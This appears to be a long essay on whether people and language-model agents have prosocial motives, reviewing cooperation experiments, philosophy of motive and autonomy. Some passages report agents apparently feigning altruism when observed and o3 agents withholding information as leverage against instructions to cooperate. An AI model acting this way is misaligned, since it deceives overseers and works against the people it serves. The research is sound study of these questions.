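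The comparison supports only part of that reading. It suggests that ten rounds with altruists had little lasting effect, although three runs per condition could easily miss a modest one. It isn't evidence against a generous tendency the agents had from the start, because that would raise giving in both groups equally. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave generously even when there was no future round in which others could return the favor. If a person did this, experimenters who had ruled out misunderstanding would count it as some evidence of a social motive. The paper's summary that most agents reverted to self-interest fits GPT-4.1 much better than Gemini-2.5-Flash.

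Even GPT-4.1 had an exception. During the ten rounds, its agents gave more relative to their beliefs when their contributions were public and two altruists were present. Hu and colleagues call this the "Chameleon Effect". They suspect that the model was feigning altruism under scrutiny, and say that its immediate return to self-interest confirmed this. But their results show that agents from this condition gave about 2 tokens more in the final game, after the scrutiny had ended. Elsewhere they explain this extra giving as a strategic mask that persisted. If selfishness and generosity after the scrutiny ends both count as signs of a mask, no result could count against the explanation. The exception may also be a chance finding, since the analysis tested many combinations of conditions.

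### What could a disposition be in a language model?

Hu's agents could carry a lesson into the last game only as text, whereas a person who plays with generous partners may be changed by the experience. A language model's output depends on its weights (the numbers set during training) and its context (the text it receives when someone uses it). The weights stayed the same throughout these games, and after round ten the context contained little more than the summary. Hu and colleagues equate learning a cooperative value with a change in the weights. By that standard, no agent could have internalised a norm, however the games went.

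*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) supports a more lenient standard. It argues that language models can learn after training, even though their weights are frozen, because they also learn from examples in their context. A model loses what it learned when the context disappears, but people forget things too. On this view, an agent has internalised a norm if its summary contains a sentence like "everyone should contribute fully" that guides its later choices. The last game would then test whether the summary preserved such a sentence and whether the agent acted on it. Experimenters could check this by giving the summary of an agent from a group with altruists to an agent from a group without them.

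A norm also involves a belief about what one ought to do, as well as a prediction about what others typically do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) asked agents for both after every round of a public goods game. When an agent had given less than it said one ought to give, it tended to give more in the next round, by about 0.2 tokens for each token of shortfall. This held for Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B but not for GPT-4o-mini, which often reported no norm at all. Asking the questions also raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, because the answers became part of later prompts. Hu and colleagues asked their agents only for predictions, so we can't tell from their data whether the agents held a norm in this sense.

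A prosocial disposition is more general than a norm about one game. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, an agent has a desire if ascribing that desire makes good sense of its behaviour across many situations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if the agent's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this idea to a simulated character whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character went on to have many conversations that would be hard to explain without that goal. Other philosophers also require the right kind of internal representation, which behavioural experiments alone cannot establish.

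The party planner's goal came from its description, so the same model with a different description would have had a different goal. We therefore need to say which system we think has a disposition. If the tendency lies in the weights, it should persist in new conversations and under many different instructions. If it comes from a standing instruction, it belongs to the agent made up of the model and that instruction, and it can persist with new partners as long as the instruction remains. If it depends on the record of one game, it may disappear when that record is removed.

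Some apparent dispositions to cooperate depend on how the options are worded. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several wordings of the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models cooperated nearly every time when the options were labeled Cooperate and Defect. When the labels were Circle and Square, all four models played a noisy mixture of the two moves. A preference for the word "Cooperate" explains both results, but concern for the other player doesn't explain why changing the labels changed the models' choices.

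The amount of history can matter as much as the wording. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma with a history of length one, but only 25% of the time with a history of length 80. Five other models always cooperated at both lengths. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) found that three models' recommendations to cooperate depended more on cues about what the community believed than on the material stakes. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Like the models, they failed to give more when each token did more good, and many who shared fairly in plain view avoided finding out whom they might hurt. These findings are evidence against a simple concern for others' payoffs in both people and models, but they don't rule out a weaker tendency that depends on circumstances.

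Results for one model may not hold for another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5% for four Anthropic models and between 1.5% and 6.3% for two small OpenAI models. It also notes that nobody has tested whether such differences persist across model generations.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

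Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied agents that lost nothing by helping one another. Ten agents running on the same model held different pieces of information and needed one another's pieces to complete tasks. Each completed task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

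In such a game, an agent that gives any positive weight to other agents' earnings should help them. An agent with no concern for the others should also help, because it is following its instructions. Helping is therefore weak evidence of a prosocial disposition. Deliberately withholding help suggests that an agent neither cares about the others nor follows its instructions.

Agents can also fail because they play badly. Yadav and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece, so the agents only had to respond. In another, it answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the 204 that a program with a perfect strategy completed.

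| Model | Agents do everything | System makes the requests | System answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 played almost perfectly when the system shared information for it, and very poorly when it had to share information itself. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly at cooperation. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was bad at requesting information and submitting tasks. General ability did not predict performance, although eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

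The results for o3-mini don't fit this explanation well. When the agents did everything, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests and completed half of the possible tasks. When the system made the requests, it completed only 17%. A willing helper should do better when others reliably ask for what they need. But the automated requests may have overwhelmed the agents or changed how they understood the game, so a low completion rate in this condition doesn't measure unwillingness alone.

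Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. Hiding the other agents' revenues, the public messages and each agent's own earlier thoughts had mixed effects: GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared almost tripled o3's output, as one would expect if o3 had given little weight to the others' earnings. But explicit instructions to request what it needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks also raised o3's output, by 83%, without changing anyone's payoffs. For GPT-5-mini, the instructions raised output more than the bonus did. Some of what looked like unwillingness to cooperate may therefore have been a failure to understand what cooperation required.

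### How much does written reasoning reveal?

Language-model agents can write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer a direct view of their motives. Yadav and colleagues examined 8,807 passages of this reasoning. They found that 39% of o3's passages explicitly mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and bargaining brought the group no benefit.

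Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's text may justify a choice without having caused it. The o3 passages are still some evidence because o3's behaviour independently supports them. An agent that treats information as something to sell should withhold it when sharing pays nothing and release it when sharing earns a bonus, and o3 roughly did this. Without such a check, we can infer little from the absence of hostile reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini wrote about withholding in only 0.3% of its passages and still had the worst result, because it played badly.

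Hu and colleagues used a cruder method, counting words related to cooperation, self-interest, risk and trust in their agents' reasoning, which they analysed in Chinese. When altruists were present, the agents used words about risk less often but did not use words about cooperation more often. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents had stopped worrying about risk without developing moral concern.

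The differences were tiny. The frequency of risk words fell from 0.83 to 0.80 per hundred characters, about a tenth of the typical variation between responses. The word lists also fit the game badly. The Chinese word for "contribution" counts as cooperative, but an agent that has decided to contribute nothing may well use it. The word for "earnings" counts as selfish, even when the agent is discussing the group's earnings. These counts can't distinguish an agent that cares about the group from one that merely describes the rules.

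### The same models under different rules

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave agents an openly selfish goal, telling each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran with and without a reasoning step.

In a single round with no supporting rules, nearly all the models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of several mechanisms that give a selfish player a reason to cooperate:

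- Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round.
- Under reputation, players met new partners each round and saw records of those partners' past behaviour.
- Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to a published plan.
- Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The scores below put the payoff when everyone defects at 0 and the payoff when everyone cooperates at 1.

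| Rules | Average score |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners too | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

The same models, given the same instruction, went from almost never cooperating to cooperating a great deal when the rules changed. They behaved like Ben, who cooperates because of the fine. Most of their written justifications cited their own payoffs, and in the games without a mechanism hardly any mentioned trust or the common good. Tewolde explains in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms are designed to work even if players don't care about each other's welfare.

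Defection doesn't prove that a model lacks prosocial dispositions, because a model that would be generous if left to itself will defect if it obeys an instruction to maximise its own points. In Hu's one-round game, Gemini-2.5-Flash was generous to strangers, while the later Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in CoopEval's one-round games. But the model version, the game and the prompt all differed, so we can't conclude from these results that Gemini models became less generous.

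The models didn't calculate their self-interest perfectly either. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. If players use the grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then always defecting, selfish players can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is at least (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues tried 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and found little difference under repetition, which is compatible with selfish calculation because all three values are above the threshold. With reputation, however, the models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what we would expect from selfish players.

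Cooperation can also spread through a population without any model becoming more cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a society in which people gradually switched to whichever models earned the most points. With repeated play, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 because models that did well in a cooperative environment replaced those that did not. Without a mechanism such as repetition, the same process drove out GPT-4o, and cooperation almost disappeared.

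### Similar averages from different decision rules

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues show why a human-like cooperation rate isn't evidence of human motives. They compared nine openly available models with the human volunteers and chose the closest match, llama4:16x17b, for detailed study. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as the volunteers' did. Some of this similarity is due to the selection, since other models given the same incentives produced very different curves.

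Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely players were to cooperate next, given whether they had just cooperated or defected and what share of their neighbours had cooperated. On a regular grid, after a defection, a larger share of cooperating neighbours shifted the agents' chance of cooperating in the opposite direction to the humans'. After cooperating, the agents' chance of cooperating again typically differed from the humans' by about 40 percentage points.

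Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. This often brought the spread of individual cooperation rates closer to the human data, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's. A simulation can therefore predict a group's average fairly well and still be wrong about how its members would react to a new incentive. The agents could still have some other kind of prosocial disposition, but average cooperation rates similar to people's are no reason to assume that they do.

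### Training agents to cooperate

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's weights, which makes a lasting disposition more plausible. They had a larger model, Kimi-K2, generate arguments for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between teams, then trained Qwen3-14B on those arguments to produce what they call a seed agent. In every round, each team's five members discuss what to do and then vote.

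Teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 25% of rounds. One seed agent raised this to 62%, and a team of only seed agents cooperated in 96%. Training the same model on general reasoning problems had almost no effect. Five agents trained this way cooperated in 31% of rounds, which shows that the content of the training mattered, not just the amount.

Hsing and colleagues also tested 100 of the seed agents in a new task, Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents need two resources and must trade to survive. They instructed the agents to exploit others and compared them with 100 unmodified agents given the same instruction. The seed agents completed 92% of their attempted trades, compared with 22% for the unmodified agents. This is the best evidence in these studies for a tendency stored in a model's weights, because the behaviour carried over to a different game despite a contrary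 instruction.

It is less clear that this tendency is prosocial. Trading benefits both sides in Sugarscape, and 85% of the seeds survived to old age, compared with 13% of the unmodified agents, so a selfish agent that understood the game would also trade. Hsing and colleagues point out that the seeds' moral self-rating moved towards altruism, but it rose by only 0.046 from −0.8, on a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism). The seeds' written arguments about collective welfare are also weak evidence of motive, because the seeds were trained by imitating such arguments.

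Cooperation also spread to new partners. One Qwen3-14B seed raised cooperation in teams of LLaMA-3.1-8B agents from about 65% to 92%, and had a smaller and less reliable effect on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. In a public goods game, unmodified agents raised their average contribution from 58.5 to 73.4 as the number of seeds grew from zero to four. Persuasion seems to have been important, because cooperation fell from 62% to 38% when Hsing and colleagues let a single seed announce its vote but not argue for it.

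In Sugarscape, where agents met in pairs, cooperation spread much less. Neutral agents completed about 35% of trades with one another when there were no seeds, and only 38% when seeds made up half the population. Towards the end of the simulations, however, neutral agents traded with one another much more successfully when half the population were seeds than when there were none.

Hsing and colleagues tested whether teammates had adopted the norm themselves by waiting until teams were cooperating at a high rate and then replacing the seeds with unmodified agents. In teams that had contained three seeds, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the usual 25%. Cooperation persisted most in stories about subjects such as a pandemic and least when the game was abstract. But the remaining agents could see that cooperation had worked in earlier rounds, and even a selfish player may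 keep cooperating with a team that has cooperated reliably.

The same method can spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained an agent to argue for defecting and placed it among LLaMA-3.1-8B agents, whose cooperation rate fell from 62% to 13%. The unmodified agents followed persuasive teammates toward either cooperation or defection, which looks more like susceptibility to argument than a stable concern for others. Hsing and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a test in which agents that once played with a seed start a fresh game with one another, with no record of earlier success to sustain their cooperation.

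## Why should motives matter if the results are good?

Finding out whether people or AI agents have prosocial dispositions takes careful experiments, and someone who cares mainly about results may doubt that they are worth the effort. Consequentialists, who judge acts, rules and character traits by their consequences, have a good argument for this doubt.

In a hypothetical village, every household pays towards a shared well and gets clean water. Nobody has lied to the villagers or threatened them, and the well takes no water from anyone else. Half of the households pay because they care about their neighbours, and the other half because the pump unlocks only for households that have paid. If the two halves swapped motives overnight, nobody would have less water, money or freedom the next morning, so it is hard to see who could complain. A consequentialist can still be interested in the villagers'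 motives, but only because they help to predict who would keep paying if the lock broke.

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action, though much to do with the worth of the agent. Someone who saves a drowning person does right whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. In a note to a later edition, Mill added that motives affect our opinion of a person especially when they reveal a lasting disposition likely to produce useful or harmful acts.

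### Kant's shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant gave motives a much larger role. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even children, because honesty is good for business. Kant thinks the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but that his honesty has no moral worth. The philosopher J. David Velleman contrasts him with a second shopkeeper, who would like to short-change his customers and refrains only because it would be wrong. For Kant, the second shopkeeper's honesty does have moral worth.

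This verdict concerns only the shopkeeper, not the whole transaction. Customers get the right change in both shops, so the outcome is equally good for them. *About the Groundwork*, a commentary on Kant's book, points out that a wrong act can also have moral worth. For example, someone might hand a lost wallet to the wrong person, sincerely believing that she owes it to him.

Moral worth in Kant's sense also differs from a prosocial disposition. The second shopkeeper acts out of respect for duty and may care nothing for his customers. Kant also describes a sympathetic person who enjoys making others happy, and denies that this kindness has moral worth if it comes only from inclination. A town whose people are kind only from inclination could therefore be prosocial and still fall short of Kant's standard.

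In some cases, however, the motive is part of what makes the outcome good. In an example Michael Stocker gave in 1976, you are recovering in hospital and a friend visits. You thank him, and he says he came only because it was his duty. You still had company for the afternoon, but you valued the visit partly because you thought he wanted to see you. A consequentialist can count this as a worse result than a visit from a friend who wanted to come. The well is different, because the water is the same whatever the neighbours feel. Most of the cooperation that economists measure, such as paying taxes or keeping to a fishing quota, is more like the well than the visit.

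### Will the cooperation last?

A more practical reason to care about motives is that cooperation based on rewards or surveillance can fail when these disappear. Suppose an inspector watches the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, catches a fraction *q* of all defections and imposes a fine of *F* points each time. Against a cooperator, a selfish player compares the 3 points from cooperating with the 5 − *qF* she expects from defecting, so she cooperates if the expected fine, *qF*, is above 2. If the fine is 4 points, the inspector has to catch more than half of all defections. If budget cuts reduce the share to 40%, every selfish player has a reason to defect, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier cooperation rate alone.

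A player who gives the other player's points a weight of *w* values cooperating at 3 + 3*w* and defecting at 5 − *qF*, so she cooperates if *qF* is above 2 − 3*w*. With a weight of only 0.2, an expected fine above 1.4 is enough, so she cooperates as long as the inspector catches more than 35% of defections. With a weight above 2/3, she cooperates even without an inspector. Even mild concern for others can therefore keep cooperation going when enforcement weakens and reduce the enforcement needed in the meantime.

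This argument does not refute the consequentialist, who already accepted that motives help with prediction. It also depends on whether the motive is more durable than the incentive. A shop's need for customers may outlast its owner's kindness. Concern for others can also be fragile. In the experiment with hidden payoffs, many people avoided finding out whom their choices would hurt.

### Fining late parents

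Adding an incentive can also change the reasons people already had. The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000). *A Fine is a Price* studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any children whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child (a little under $3) for parents at least ten minutes late, while the other four never had a fine. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without giving a reason.

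The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the figures for the individual centres.

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled during the fine and stayed high after it ended. The six centres had about 34 children each, so roughly 95% of pick-ups were on time before the fine and 90% during it. An observer who saw only these rates would have called the parents cooperative in both periods.

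Parents became less punctual when the fine was introduced, not when it was removed, so the fine had not been keeping them punctual. Many people take this to mean that the fine destroyed a moral motive. Parents who had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a patient teacher now felt that they were buying a service. Gneezy and Rustichini offer this explanation, but they also offer one that assumes everyone is entirely selfish. The contract did not say what would happen to late parents, who may have feared that the owner would eventually exclude their child. In this account, parents inferred from the small fine that she would do nothing worse. They could then be late more often, and they had no reason to become more punctual when the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not refute either explanation.

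A laboratory experiment gives more direct evidence about motives. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Anyone who didn't do the work kept the money but left a partner with more to do. In one group they faced no penalty, in another they had to pay the partner a small amount, and in a third they had to pay the partner in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups. But when the researchers separated participants by how much weight they usually gave to others' payoffs, the penalties made prosocial participants less reliable and selfish ones more reliable, and the two effects cancelled out. When the money went to the experimenter, so that nobody could regard it as compensating the partner, prosocial participants became more likely to do the work.

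This supports the idea that some people treat a fine as a price. It also shows why an unchanged cooperation rate can be misleading. After such a payment, the same amount of cooperation may come more from selfish people responding to the payment and less from people who would have cooperated without it.

### Rules that work for selfish people

Fines can also work much as their designers intend. Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month to 96. The fine ranged from €1 to €10 per quarter-hour, depending on the family's income, and the town could exclude the children of persistent offenders. Parents had helped design the scheme over the course of a year, and the town justified it by explaining how lateness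 affected staff.

The evidence is weaker than that from the Haifa experiment because no centres served as a comparison group. The figure for 2012 is an extrapolation from the 11 centres that had kept usable records. In those centres, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, although three centres recorded an increase. Deschamps and Pénin credit the consultation, the reasons the town gave and the structure of the penalties, but their data can't separate the effects of these. Parents may have come on time out of self-interest, because of the larger fine and the threat of exclusion, or out of consideration, after hearing about a teacher who has children of her own to collect.

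Traffic fines are a simpler case. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) reports that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine increased. Drivers convicted of violent or property offences ran more red lights on average, but a given percentage increase in the fine reduced their violations by about the same percentage as other drivers'. Pedestrians benefit from the reduction whether or not drivers care about them.

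Kant himself defended institutions of this kind. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent. Each devil would want laws for the others while secretly wishing to exempt himself, and a good constitution would make their selfish aims check one another. The AI agents that almost never cooperated began to do so most of the time once they could sign binding contracts, which is a small example of the same idea.

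Selfish participants may still stop supporting an institution. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This process can include competition between individuals. They argue that an arrangement works only while the participants accept it, because people who come to see it as illegitimate will resist it, evade it or leave. On this account, people don't have to love one another to sustain an arrangement, but they do have to find it acceptable. That may help explain why consulting parents was useful in Asnières.

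### What rules cannot cover

Even a well-designed institution cannot tie its rules to facts that a court cannot verify. Suppose a lake can replace 10 tonnes of fish after a warm spring and 4 tonnes after a cold one. The fishers can see which kind of spring it was, but they cannot prove it in court, so the law must set the same limit every year. A limit of 4 tonnes wastes 6 tonnes in warm years, while a limit of 10 lets selfish fishers deplete the lake in cold years. If the limit is 10, fishers who care about one another's future catches can still stop at 4 in cold years.

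*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) states this idea as a theorem. It applies when, whatever rule the designer chooses from those available, there is some chance of a situation in which selfish agents cannot sustain any outcome that is best for the group, because at least one of them would gain by departing from it. In that case, even the best equilibrium among selfish agents produces less total welfare on average than the group could have had.

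The conclusion follows almost immediately from the condition, so the argument's importance depends on how often the condition holds. The condition would fail if a designer could make unlimited payments that depended on the right outcome. Huang and colleagues consider such complete control unrealistic and attribute the problem to facts that contracts cannot describe or enforce.

Huang and colleagues model a prosocial agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of the group, including itself. In a two-player game, this is the same as giving the other player's points a weight of λ / (1 + λ), so the weight of 2/3 that makes Ana cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to a λ of 2. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium once λ is high enough. But the agents have to know which outcome is best, so concern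 for others would not help fishers who could not tell a warm spring from a cold one. If the game has several equilibria, the agents may also settle on a worse one.

A separate theorem concerns each agent's own payoff. It applies to social dilemmas where, as in the prisoner's dilemma, an individual earns more by defecting whatever the others do, but cooperating always increases the group's total. Selfish agents all defect if no rule stops them, so each would earn more if everyone were prosocial enough to cooperate. The theorem does not imply that an agent gains by becoming prosocial alone. If Ana cooperates with a selfish player who faces no fine, she earns 0 and would have earned more by defecting.

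Huang and colleagues tested their ideas on five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. In one set of prisoner's dilemmas, each agent chose whether to cooperate and whether to put in high or low effort. Contracts could refer to cooperation but not to effort. The table gives average welfare scores as percentages, where 100 is the best outcome for the group.

| What the agents were told to maximise | No agreement | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
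|---|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| No such instruction | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| The group's total payoff | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated about 82% of the time, but their welfare score was about 40% because they put in less effort, which the contract did not cover. When the game did not include effort, the difference between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts fell from about 60 percentage points to 16 and was no longer statistically significant.

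The high scores in the bottom row are less informative because Huang and colleagues made those agents prosocial by telling them to maximise the group's total. The scores mainly show that the models could follow this instruction. The middle row is more surprising. Models given no instruction about whose payoff to maximise did badly on their own, but once they had agreed on a plan they did almost as well as the prosocial agents, even though nobody enforced the plan. A tendency to keep agreements could explain this without any general concern for the group. Similarly, people who keep their word might achieve most of what altruists could.

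In a second set of simulations, agents fished from a shared pond over several months. Moving from the least to the most prosocial setting increased the group's total gains by about 120 units on average, compared with about 30 for an unenforced agreement. Enforced contracts did not increase gains, partly because the agents set needlessly low catch limits. But a single selfish agent could make the fish stock collapse, and could do relatively well while the others held back. High average prosociality is therefore not always enough. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might inspect one another's code before agreeing to work together.

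### Learning from impure motives

People who cooperate for selfish reasons may come to cooperate for better ones. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we become just by doing just acts, as we become builders by building. He then considers the objection that people who do just acts seem to be just already. He replies that someone can write a grammatical sentence by chance or with a teacher's help before he knows grammar. In the same way, a person can do a just act without yet doing it as a just person does, which means knowing what he is doing, choosing the act for its own sake and acting from a settled character.

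On this view, motives at one moment give an incomplete picture. A child who shares her toys to please her father may be learning to share. But people can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. If the Haifa parents did come to see lateness as something they could buy, the fine gave them three months of practice in thinking that way. Researchers could test for habituation by withdrawing a reward after different lengths of time. If people who had practised longer were more likely to keep cooperating, and were not expecting the reward to return, that would support Aristotle's view.

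Jon Elster, a political theorist who studied constitutional assemblies, described how selfish motives can improve conduct without becoming less selfish. He called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. Suppose the owner of the largest farm in a valley wants as much irrigation water as possible. He can't persuade a public meeting by saying this, so he proposes sharing the water by acreage, which he says is fair to everyone. The others notice that this rule suits him, so he adds a guaranteed minimum for small farms to seem sincere. When the canal needs repairs the next year, someone suggests sharing the cost by acreage too. He has to agree or admit that he never believed in the principle. He still cares only about his own farm, but the small farms are better off than if he had bargained for as much as he could get.

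This works only when listeners can recognise a self-serving argument and remember it later, and when the speaker needs their support. A farmer who controls the only source of water has no need for hypocrisy. Elster also recognised that an audience can make speakers more rigid, because changing their minds in public is embarrassing. Even so, his argument gives a consequentialist a reason to care how a group makes decisions, since the same selfish people may behave much better at an open meeting than in private negotiations.

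### When evidence about motives is needed

A claim that a population is prosocial is a claim about motives, so it needs evidence about them. Predicting how the population will behave where the current rules don't apply also requires that evidence. A town that plans to stop inspecting its restaurants needs to know why their kitchens are clean, and anyone who gives a person or an AI agent work that nobody can check needs to know what motivates them. If one selfish member could ruin the whole arrangement, knowing the average level of concern for others is not enough. The group needs evidence about each member, or a rule that limits the damage any one of them can do.

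Someone who only wants to know whether an existing arrangement is acceptable can often ignore motives. If the incentives will stay in place and people can see what others do, it is enough to find out who bears the burdens, who benefits, whether anyone was threatened or deceived, and whether people can object. An inspector who visits Kant's shopkeeper can check his scales and prices. Kind motives would not make up for faulty scales, and if the scales are accurate and the prices fair, his customers lose nothing when she never learns why he is honest.

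Testing motives can also be risky. To find out who would pay for the well without the lock, the villagers would have to leave the pump open for a while. Some households might then learn they could get water for free, and others might stop paying when they noticed. If the lock works and everyone accepts the terms, the villagers may reasonably decide not to run this test.

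## When does encouraging cooperation undermine autonomy?

People sometimes accept the terms on which they cooperate because someone has trained them to. The psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined a community built on such training in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). The community's founder, Frazier, shows it to visitors including Burris, a psychology professor who narrates the book, and Castle, a sceptical philosopher.

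Children in Walden Two finish their ethical training by the age of six. At three or four, each child gets a lollipop coated in powdered sugar, so that a single lick leaves a mark, and may eat it later only if it is unmarked. The children learn to put it out of sight, and later to wear it around their necks for hours without thinking about it. In another lesson, children come home hungry from a long walk and have to stand in front of steaming bowls of soup for five minutes. Later still, a coin toss decides which half may sit down and which half must wait another five minutes. Frazier reports that the losers seldom show any aggression towards the winners. When Castle asks whether children who miss a picnic get jealous, Mrs. Nash, who looks after them, doesn't understand the question.

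The adults enjoy sharing work and goods, and nobody forces them to do it. They would probably keep cooperating without inspectors or fines, so we can grant that they are prosocial and still ask whether they are autonomous. In lines quoted on the site Quotewise, Frazier says that the members "nevertheless feel free" because the community's design controls their wishes and not just their behaviour. But Skinner wrote in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* that people who act because of past rewards feel free, and that it is a mistake to infer from this that they are free.

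### What would make their wishes their own?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual conditions for autonomy into two groups. Competence covers abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own. Skinner's characters have more self-control than most of us, so the dispute is mainly about authenticity.

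In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt examined how a person's desires relate to one another. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or share a meal. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. An addict who takes the drug while wishing he would act on his desire to stop has an unfree will, because he acts on a desire he rejects. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton.

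Adults in Walden Two who are glad that they like cooperating pass Frankfurt's test. The children there are a harder case, because someone who has seldom felt envy has had little occasion to reject it. Frankfurt also wrote, as quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that a person can feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". In Walden Two the match is Frazier's doing, not the person's own. Frankfurt later held, however, that it makes no difference how a person came to identify with a desire.

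This leaves his account open to a regress. If Frazier can train a child to want to share, he can also train her to be glad that she wants to. We could ask whether she endorses being glad, but he might have trained that too, and the same doubt arises at every further level.

Defenders of historical accounts try to stop the regress by asking how the desire arose. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, adds that endorsement does not count if it is given under conditions that effectively prevent reflection.

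Alfred Mele used an example of two philosophers to illustrate why a person's history matters to autonomy. Ann has worked hard all her life because she came to value hard work through her own judgment. Her colleague Beth valued other things until their dean had her brainwashed overnight into having exactly Ann's values. The next morning the two women have the same desires and endorse them equally. Mele thinks Beth's devotion to work isn't autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life.

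Walden Two has a similar pair. Burris, who grew up elsewhere, spends several days hearing the arguments for and against the community, leaves, and then walks back to join it. Someone born there may enjoy and endorse cooperating just as much as he does. On Frankfurt's account, we have no reason to treat them differently. On a historical account, Burris is clearly autonomous, but the other member's autonomy depends on whether she can judge the soup lessons with a clear head.

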